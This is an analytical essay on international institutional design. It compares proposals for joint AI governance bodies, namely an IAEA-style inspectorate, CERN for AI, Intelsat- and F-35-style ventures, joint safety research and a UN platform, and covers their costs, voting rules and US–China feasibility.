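Most organisations require a member to give between six months and a year's notice before leaving. In the repeated game described earlier, a state that stops cooperating without warning gets a payoff of 5 while the other side is still cooperating. If it has to cooperate until its notice runs out, it gets the usual 3 until then and 1 after the deal ends, so it gains nothing from surprise. The notice period also gives the other members time to negotiate or find replacement funding.

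This works only if the departing country honours the notice period. In March 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, then suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it claimed that only that one day remained. A founding text can prevent this by stating that a country that suspends its notice must begin the full period again if it later decides to leave. A very long notice period also weakens the reassurance that the right to leave gives hesitant countries, particularly when a majority could outvote them.

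**Should the treaty expire?** A fixed term makes members decide whether they still want the agreement, which is useful if the technology may change. But the treaty can lapse if a dispute keeps members from renewing it in time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Members can still leave a treaty with an indefinite term. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Russian intermediate-range missiles had no end date, and the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

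Negotiators could instead give different parts of an agreement different lifetimes. Numerical limits might expire after five years unless members renew them, while inspections and data exchange continue. If talks on new limits failed, each member would still know what the others were doing.

Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted several sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea, but none took effect because too few countries formally accepted them. Under a new convention adopted in 1974, most technical changes take effect on a set date unless enough members object. The Montreal Protocol and the International Health Regulations have similar procedures. These work best for technical standards or lists of chemicals, because a government bound to a major new duty it voted against may leave.

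**What will members get in an ordinary year?** Technical organisations have survived unusually well. The bodies that coordinate telecommunications, post, and weights and measures all date from before 1880 and still operate. A commission founded in 1856 kept the lower Danube open to shipping and funded itself by charging ships. It lasted until 1939, even though its members fought one another in the First World War and the victors then removed Germany, Austria, Russia and Turkey.

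An institution that deals with a hidden danger can partly copy technical bodies by giving each member something worth paying for in itself, such as test results, training or early warnings. Providing these services also gives the institution a reason to employ permanent technical staff. But technical bodies survive partly because their work is uncontroversial. Governments may keep a nuclear monitoring network running for its earthquake data, but no government will give up a weapon it wants for the sake of that data.

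### Flexible enough to survive, firm enough to matter

An agreement that lets members do whatever they like may last for decades without reducing the risk. The International Whaling Commission has tried both loose and strict limits. For years its quotas were too high, and the Soviet Union, a member, secretly killed far more whales than it reported. In 1982 the commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling. Canada left that year, and Iceland left in 1992 but returned ten years later. Norway stayed but used its right to object, so the ban does not bind it. Japan spent years trying to overturn the moratorium and announced in 2018 that it would leave.

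The International Whaling Commission survived the departure of Japan and other members, and large-scale commercial whaling mostly ended. Japan stopped hunting whales in the Antarctic when it left and now hunts them only in its own waters. Satisfying every whaling country would probably have led to more whales being killed.

An institution can keep a firm rule if the members that remain after others leave can still achieve most of the goal. This was true of whaling, because few countries wanted to continue it. It is not true of a limit on two rival arsenals, where one exit ends the deal, or of a campaign to eradicate a disease from a country that has left. Agreements like these need to make it easier for a dissatisfied member to get temporary relief from the rule, as long as it keeps admitting inspectors.

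Flexibility can also reward threats. If members make concessions whenever one of them announces that it will leave, others will learn to make the same threat. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recommend regular reviews in which all members raise their complaints together. A government with a serious grievance can then raise it before threatening to leave, and the others can judge its demands alongside everyone else's.

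### Signs that a body has become inactive

Researchers often wait for ten years without a full meeting before they count an organisation as dead, which is far too late for members who want to save it. Gray proposes comparing its meetings and activities with its own past record, to separate a temporary dip from a lasting decline. The following changes deserve attention if they persist for several years:

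- Full meetings become rarer or shorter, or members send officials who cannot make decisions.
- Technical posts stay empty, and experienced staff move to rival organisations.
- Members stop supplying data, so new reports repeat old figures.
- Governments take urgent problems to another forum, even though this body has the mandate.
- Nobody files a complaint, requests an inspection or proposes an amendment, although the danger has changed.

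## Judging the proposals for joint AI institutions

The most ambitious joint institutions for AI exist only as proposals, so they have no record of attendance or payment to examine. Nearly all draw on the design of an older body, such as a nuclear inspectorate, a physics laboratory or a satellite company. The older body's record is a useful guide only where AI shares the conditions that made that body work.

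### An inspectorate like the nuclear agency

In 2023 António Guterres and others suggested an AI version of the IAEA, without saying much about what it would do. The Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) proposed a more detailed version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His agency would write safety standards, check that developers follow them, and help more countries benefit from advanced AI. It would grow out of the network of national AI institutes, which would begin by testing new models and sharing the results. Governments would then agree on common thresholds, compare companies' claims with independent findings, and eventually let inspectors into data centres.

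A companion treaty would bar countries that didn't meet the agency's standards from importing the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks suppliers could control chips more easily than nuclear goods. Each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

Critics of the idea say that governments agreed on the nuclear danger when the IAEA began in 1957 but do not agree on the danger from AI. Belfield answers that the leading states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will narrow the remaining disagreement. He is probably right about the testing, but a government can accept that a danger exists and still refuse a common authority, as the United States did at the UN in 2025.

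Belfield answers the objection that AI is only software by arguing that training it still takes huge buildings that use a lot of power. He concedes that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms or training spread across many sites changed that.

Building these institutions quickly enough is a harder problem. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and the full system took decades to build. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take "years or decades" too, while AI developers release new models every few months. Trager and colleagues proposed a lighter alternative in 2023, which would certify each country's rules instead of inspecting individual projects, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national regulators. This would need fewer inspectors, but other governments would learn less about any particular data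 centre.

The IAEA's board is a useful model for seating the leading powers. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), 13 of the board's 35 seats go to countries chosen for their nuclear capability, and members elect the other 22 for two-year terms. A similar board for AI would guarantee the United States and China seats without giving either a veto.

### A laboratory like CERN

People use "CERN for AI" to mean at least two very different things. One is a public research centre that would work alongside private developers. *Building CERN for AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a centre that would study how AI systems reach their answers, build large models that people can trust, and develop applications and hardware. Its members would at first be European countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The centre would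 cost €30–35 billion over three years.

The other version would replace private developers. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single international facility with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI, and a moratorium on such work everywhere else. This is very different from CERN, which has never prevented others from building particle accelerators. Because the moratorium would be a form of mutual restraint, MAGIC would need the United States and China to take part from the start, and a way to detect secret projects.

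Even supporters of the European version disagree about what made CERN succeed. Hoos and Irgens, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, credit an intergovernmental treaty, independence from industry and from the European Commission, and many years of purely public funding. They also stress that CERN gathers people and equipment in one place and later sends the scientists home with new skills. The Centre for Future Generations wants the EU to set up the laboratory under existing EU law, partly funded by private companies. That would be quicker than negotiating a treaty, but the laboratory would lose some of the independence that Hoos and Irgens value.

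Belfield's main objection to the parallel with CERN is that particle physics has little military use, while frontier AI has a lot. CERN publishes its results and welcomes visiting scientists from many countries. A frontier AI laboratory would have to guard its models against spies, so it could not offer much of that openness. The parallel works better for a laboratory that studies AI safety and publishes its findings, and such a laboratory might also cost less.

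### What CERN's income would buy

In July 2026 the European Commission invited companies to bid to build seven "AI gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract another €20 billion of private investment. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) put the money actually committed at about €1 billion. That is less than the 1.275 billion Swiss francs, or roughly €1.4 billion, that CERN's members and associates owe it for 2026.

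Private AI data centres are much larger. The largest now running are about one gigawatt, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that a site of that size costs $50 billion to $60 billion.

Companies rarely publish what it costs to train a model. Belfield put a frontier run at $10 million to $100 million in 2024, counting chip costs only for the share of the chips' working life that the run used. Epoch AI researchers and colleagues estimated that year that such costs were growing about 2.4-fold annually. At that rate, the cost of a frontier run would have risen from $100 million in September 2024 to $700 million by December 2026. This extrapolation could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

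| Item | Cost (€ billion) | Years of CERN's income |
|---|---|---|
| CERN's income for 2026 | 1.4 | 1 |
| One frontier training run, late 2026 (extrapolated) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| One EU gigafactory, on average | 4.3 | 3 |
| All seven gigafactories | 30 | 21 |
| Proposed European "CERN for AI", first three years | 30–35 | 21–25 |
| One-gigawatt private data centre | 44–53 | 31–38 |

The dollar figures are converted at $1.14 to the euro.

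The table overstates how much training a laboratory with CERN's income could afford. Its figures imply two frontier runs a year, but they leave out staff, failed attempts and the many smaller experiments that come first. The laboratory would also have to rent its chips. Belfield notes that building a suitable cluster usually costs about ten times as much as the run itself, which here means about €6 billion, or more than four years of the laboratory's income.

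The laboratory could instead spend half its income, €700 million a year, on its own computers. At the gigafactory plan's cost of about €43,000 per chip, including the building, that would buy some 16,000 chips a year. After four years the laboratory would own about 65,000 chips, two-thirds as many as a single gigafactory would have, and the oldest would be out of date. It could study published models closely, test safety methods on medium-sized ones, and train the occasional large model, but it could not own a leading data centre or match each new generation of commercial models.

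The European proposal would provide about eight times as much money per year, but even its full three-year budget would not pay for one of the largest private sites. The Centre for Future Generations argues that the richest developer need not win, and points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which produced strong models with relatively few resources. This is a good argument against giving up, but efficiency alone would rarely keep a laboratory ahead for long, because richer developers can copy an efficient method and run it on more chips.

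The gap with industry may also grow. Chatham House cites industry estimates that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. At that rate, they would spend as much as CERN's yearly income in little more than a day. OpenAI's chief executive has projected that a future training run could require $100 billion of capital.

### A venture like Intelsat

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, is a less familiar model. The United States led in communications satellites in the early 1960s and could have built a worldwide system alone. It chose a joint system, largely to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and to keep the telephone company AT&T from creating a monopoly that served only rich countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces the system's rapid development.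 The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964, two years after Congress passed the necessary law. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

Members invested money, paid for what they used, and received a return on their investment and access to the technology. Each member's share of the votes depended on its usage, so the United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members, which required support from at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States could then approve a launch that Europe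 opposed.

America's partners accepted Intelsat's initial terms partly because they were temporary. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly for over a decade, then lost business to regional satellites and undersea cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, adapts this design to artificial general intelligence. Forethought presents the plan as a rough draft whose details are "almost certainly off-base", but it is much more concrete than most such plans. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. They would stop training frontier models outside the project and hire companies such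 as Anthropic or OpenAI to build them inside it. Other countries that also stopped such training would get cheap access to the models and a share of the equity, while the rest would lose all AI-related trade.

The United States would have 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Countries that accept the rules would share 10%, and the project would sell the remaining 23%. The United States could decide most questions alone, but releasing a model or changing its basic aims would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

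Under the first rule, the United States could end up meeting the two-thirds requirement by itself. Companies could buy equity but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and the project counted only the remaining shares, the United States would hold 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%. The second rule would then be the only check, since the United States would still need the support of five of the other eight founders. Capping American votes in the treaty, as Intelsat did in its second stage, would solve this.

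The partners would also have physical protection. Every founder would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, and each would hold part of an encrypted copy of the models. But half the computing capacity would be in the United States. A government prepared to break the treaty might disable the switches first, so partners would need to test them regularly and keep enough computing capacity elsewhere to bargain with.

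Private companies now own almost all the chips used for frontier AI, whereas American government agencies developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled every rocket that could launch it. Forethought proposes funding training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that they would want the contract. But it expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and doubts that governments could easily invest so much in one project.

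*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes leaving AGI development to companies and encouraging people and governments worldwide to buy shares in them. It also calls for stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation. This is probably more practical if AGI is close, because the companies already exist. A foreign shareholder would receive part of the profits but might have very little say over safety.

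Intelsat could remain mostly commercial because armed forces built separate satellite systems for their secrets. Military and civilian uses of AI may be harder to separate, since the same model might write advertisements, plan a cyberattack and analyse intelligence. Forethought suggests giving full access only to a few close allies, perhaps the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence, and less access to others. This makes the project more feasible, but it gives excluded countries more reason to fear it.

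Europe had little bargaining power in 1964 because it had no good alternative to American satellites. The United States now depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its best chips, so allies could ask for better terms than Europe got, though the talks might take longer. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could push only so hard, because they also rely on American military protection.

### An American-led partnership

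Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies build frontier AI through a partnership modelled on the F-35 fighter jet programme. Lockheed Martin leads that programme, and partner countries share the cost. Partners that pay more get more access to technology, contracts and early aircraft. The programme shows that allies will put a lot of money into a sensitive American-led project, but it is also notorious for delays and overspending, as Belfield acknowledges.

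He compares the partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. He ranks the partnership first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resisting misuse. He ranks it second on security, because more members mean more places to steal from, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, which he offers as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

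The claim about misuse is fairly persuasive, since several governments would have to go along with an abuse of power. The claim about rivalry is weaker. Belfield argues that a project with a clear lead would be under less pressure to cut corners and could signal peaceful intentions more credibly. But China would be outside the project, and a country that has fallen far behind may take greater risks to catch up. He leaves agreements with adversaries to the final stage of his plan, and by then they may have spent years building a rival project.

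Allies would also be vulnerable to exclusion. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air defence system, although Turkish companies made hundreds of parts for the aircraft. Replacing the parts caused some disruption, but the programme continued and Turkey did not get its jets. To protect itself, a partner in a similar AI project would need to hold something that Washington could not replace quickly.

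### Safety research that rivals pay for together

Countries that would never build AI together might still pay for work on making it safe. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" that would bring researchers together. The main difficulties it identifies are that developers may refuse to give these researchers the access to advanced models they would need, and that the project could draw talented people away from safety work inside the companies.

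Developers could reduce the first problem by letting researchers study a model on the developers' own computers without giving them a copy. Funding people at their current universities would help with the second. A project could begin with models that anyone can download, although researchers might then miss problems that appear only in more capable systems.

Nuclear history offers some encouragement for cooperation on AI. Hatz reports a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that rivals could share simple ideas fairly easily, but that more complex technology demanded much more trust because engineers had to work closely together, which exposed secrets. By analogy, rival governments could exchange a method for testing AI models long before they would let each other's engineers adjust a model.

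There is also a case for starting safety research early. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, argues that secrecy will not give a leading developer much time for safety at the end of a race. Soviet spies penetrated even the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, and he expects important AI ideas to leak at a similar rate. Rivals would stay close behind, so the research needs to be done before anyone reaches the most dangerous stage.

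Joint research cannot make developers use the results, and by making the AI race safer, it may make joining more tempting. Its main advantage is that it can start with a few countries and little money. It also keeps some of its value if a member leaves, because nobody can take back a published method.

### A platform under the United Nations

The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, makes the broadest proposal in its report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2025). Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the report. Its contributors included the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent and academics from Britain, Germany and Brazil.

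One proposal would have the UN General Assembly authorise a platform to coordinate the UN's scattered work on AI, set standards and have some power to oversee how countries apply them. International conventions could gradually make some duties binding. Technical experts would handle routine risks, and senior politicians the most serious ones. Countries would agree in advance on emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments, halting the use of a model or freezing funds.

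The report lists 25 mechanisms and names precedents for each. Countries would assess risks as climate scientists do, review one another as members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety do, and report incidents as they report epidemics. Poorer countries would have lighter duties and receive help with training and computing.

Combining parts of successful institutions is reasonable, but the report says little about how well the originals work. It recommends the World Trade Organization's dispute system even though its appeals body is blocked, and praises the International Health Regulations, which states routinely broke in the past. It sets no budget, voting rule or timetable for the platform, and the main penalty for breaking a promise would be damage to a country's reputation.

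The report's politics may put off Washington, because it criticises export controls and exclusive "small cliques", as China often does when it complains about American policy. Basu (2026) argues in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that Beijing promotes the UN as the main channel for AI governance partly because it increasingly believes it can control the UN. Basu also found in May that developing countries had not endorsed China's own cooperation organisation. Twenty-nine countries signed the organisation's founding agreement two months later, but they may want training and equipment more than Beijing's rules.

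The platform's supporters can fairly reply that no smaller group has the standing to make rules for everyone. Information sharing and peer review could also start without a new treaty. Chatham House warns that the UN's search for consensus tends to produce the lowest common denominator, so adding members to the platform may be much easier than getting them to accept duties.

### How far the parallels hold

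Hatz thinks critics of the nuclear comparison often expect too much of it. A historical case can be useful even when the technologies differ, because it gives people a vocabulary for discussing strategy, shows which designs failed, and makes ambitious ideas easier to take seriously. People also learn something when they find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

The most relevant failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body control uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. According to one study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

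A modern project that gave the United States 52% of the votes would look to Beijing much like the Baruch Plan. Intelsat gave the United States an even larger majority and succeeded, but its founders were American allies, and the Soviet Union could stay out without endangering itself. The same voting rule may therefore work well among allies but fail completely between rivals.

Each of the other parallels fits part of the problem. Like a joint AI institution, CERN needs expensive shared equipment, but it does not need secrecy. The F-35 program needs secrecy, but a fighter jet does not keep improving after delivery or help design its successor, as an AI system could. Negotiators would do better to borrow individual rules from these projects than to copy a whole institution.

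### The same questions for every proposal

The two tables compare the six proposals, using the European version of the laboratory. Where a proposal gives no cost, the entry is a rough estimate or a comparison with an existing body.

| Proposal | Kind of good | Who must join | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Mutual restraint, with weakest-link standards | The United States and China for frontier limits, plus chipmaking countries | Perhaps hundreds of millions of euros a year, like the IAEA |
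| Laboratory | Best shot | A group of willing countries | €30–35 billion over three years |
| Intelsat-style venture | Best shot, plus restraint by members | The United States and several chipmaking allies | Hundreds of billions of dollars or more |
| American-led partnership | Best shot, mainly for members | The United States, its allies and leading companies | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Joint safety research | Best shot or better shot | Any few capable countries | From tens of millions of euros a year |
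| UN platform | Common standards, with weakest-link help | Most countries, and both leaders for binding rules | Not stated |

| Proposal | What members get | What others can check | If the United States or China leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Access to chips and assurance about rivals | Declared sites and training, but not hidden chips | Frontier limits probably collapse, and an American exit also weakens the chip penalty |
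| Laboratory | Research, training and contracts | Its publications and accounts | Neither is a member, but Washington could restrict its chips |
| Intelsat-style venture | Profits, votes and use of the models | Members' large data centres | An American exit ends it, and China's absence leaves a rival |
| American-led partnership | Technology and early access | Very little from outside | Much the same as for the venture |
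| Joint safety research | Methods they can use at home | Whether published methods work | Research continues with less money and fewer models |
| UN platform | Warnings, training and a voice | Mostly what governments choose to report | It survives as a forum but loses influence over leading developers |

### What could start without a US–China agreement

The European laboratory and joint safety research could start without either of the two leaders, the United States and China. The UN platform could begin with reports and reviews, and the inspectorate with voluntary tests by the existing network of institutes. Forethought's venture and Belfield's partnership could go ahead without China, but not without the United States. Only an agreement between the United States and China could make MAGIC's worldwide moratorium credible, or give an inspectorate authority over frontier training in both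 countries.

Chatham House considers enforceable agreements between the United States and China "politically untenable for both countries at present". The United States has most of the leading companies, so it sees no reason to constrain them through a treaty when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Chatham House thinks lasting governance may emerge only in a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating.

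*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is even more doubtful, questioning whether a durable global system is possible. It recommends that the United States focus on domestic rules. Private governance organisations, which work across borders more easily than governments do, could provide a basis for cooperation if an opportunity arose.

Others see more room for agreement. Belfield expects pressure for agreement to grow as governments harmonise their tests and worry about being undercut, although he too rules out a joint US–China laboratory. Forethought believes governments convinced AGI was close would consider terms they now dismiss. Hass and Edelman, the former officials behind the unofficial US–China talks, think the two countries can already cooperate on narrow dangers that both fear. The two governments have since agreed to open an incident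 channel.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because Chatham House is describing enforceable agreements and an incident channel doesn't enforce anything. Its objection about China also applies more to some checks than to others, since inspectors need the developer's secrets to repeat parts of a training run but not to count chips. Beijing might therefore accept a chip count sooner, though Washington would still ask why it should limit an industry it leads.
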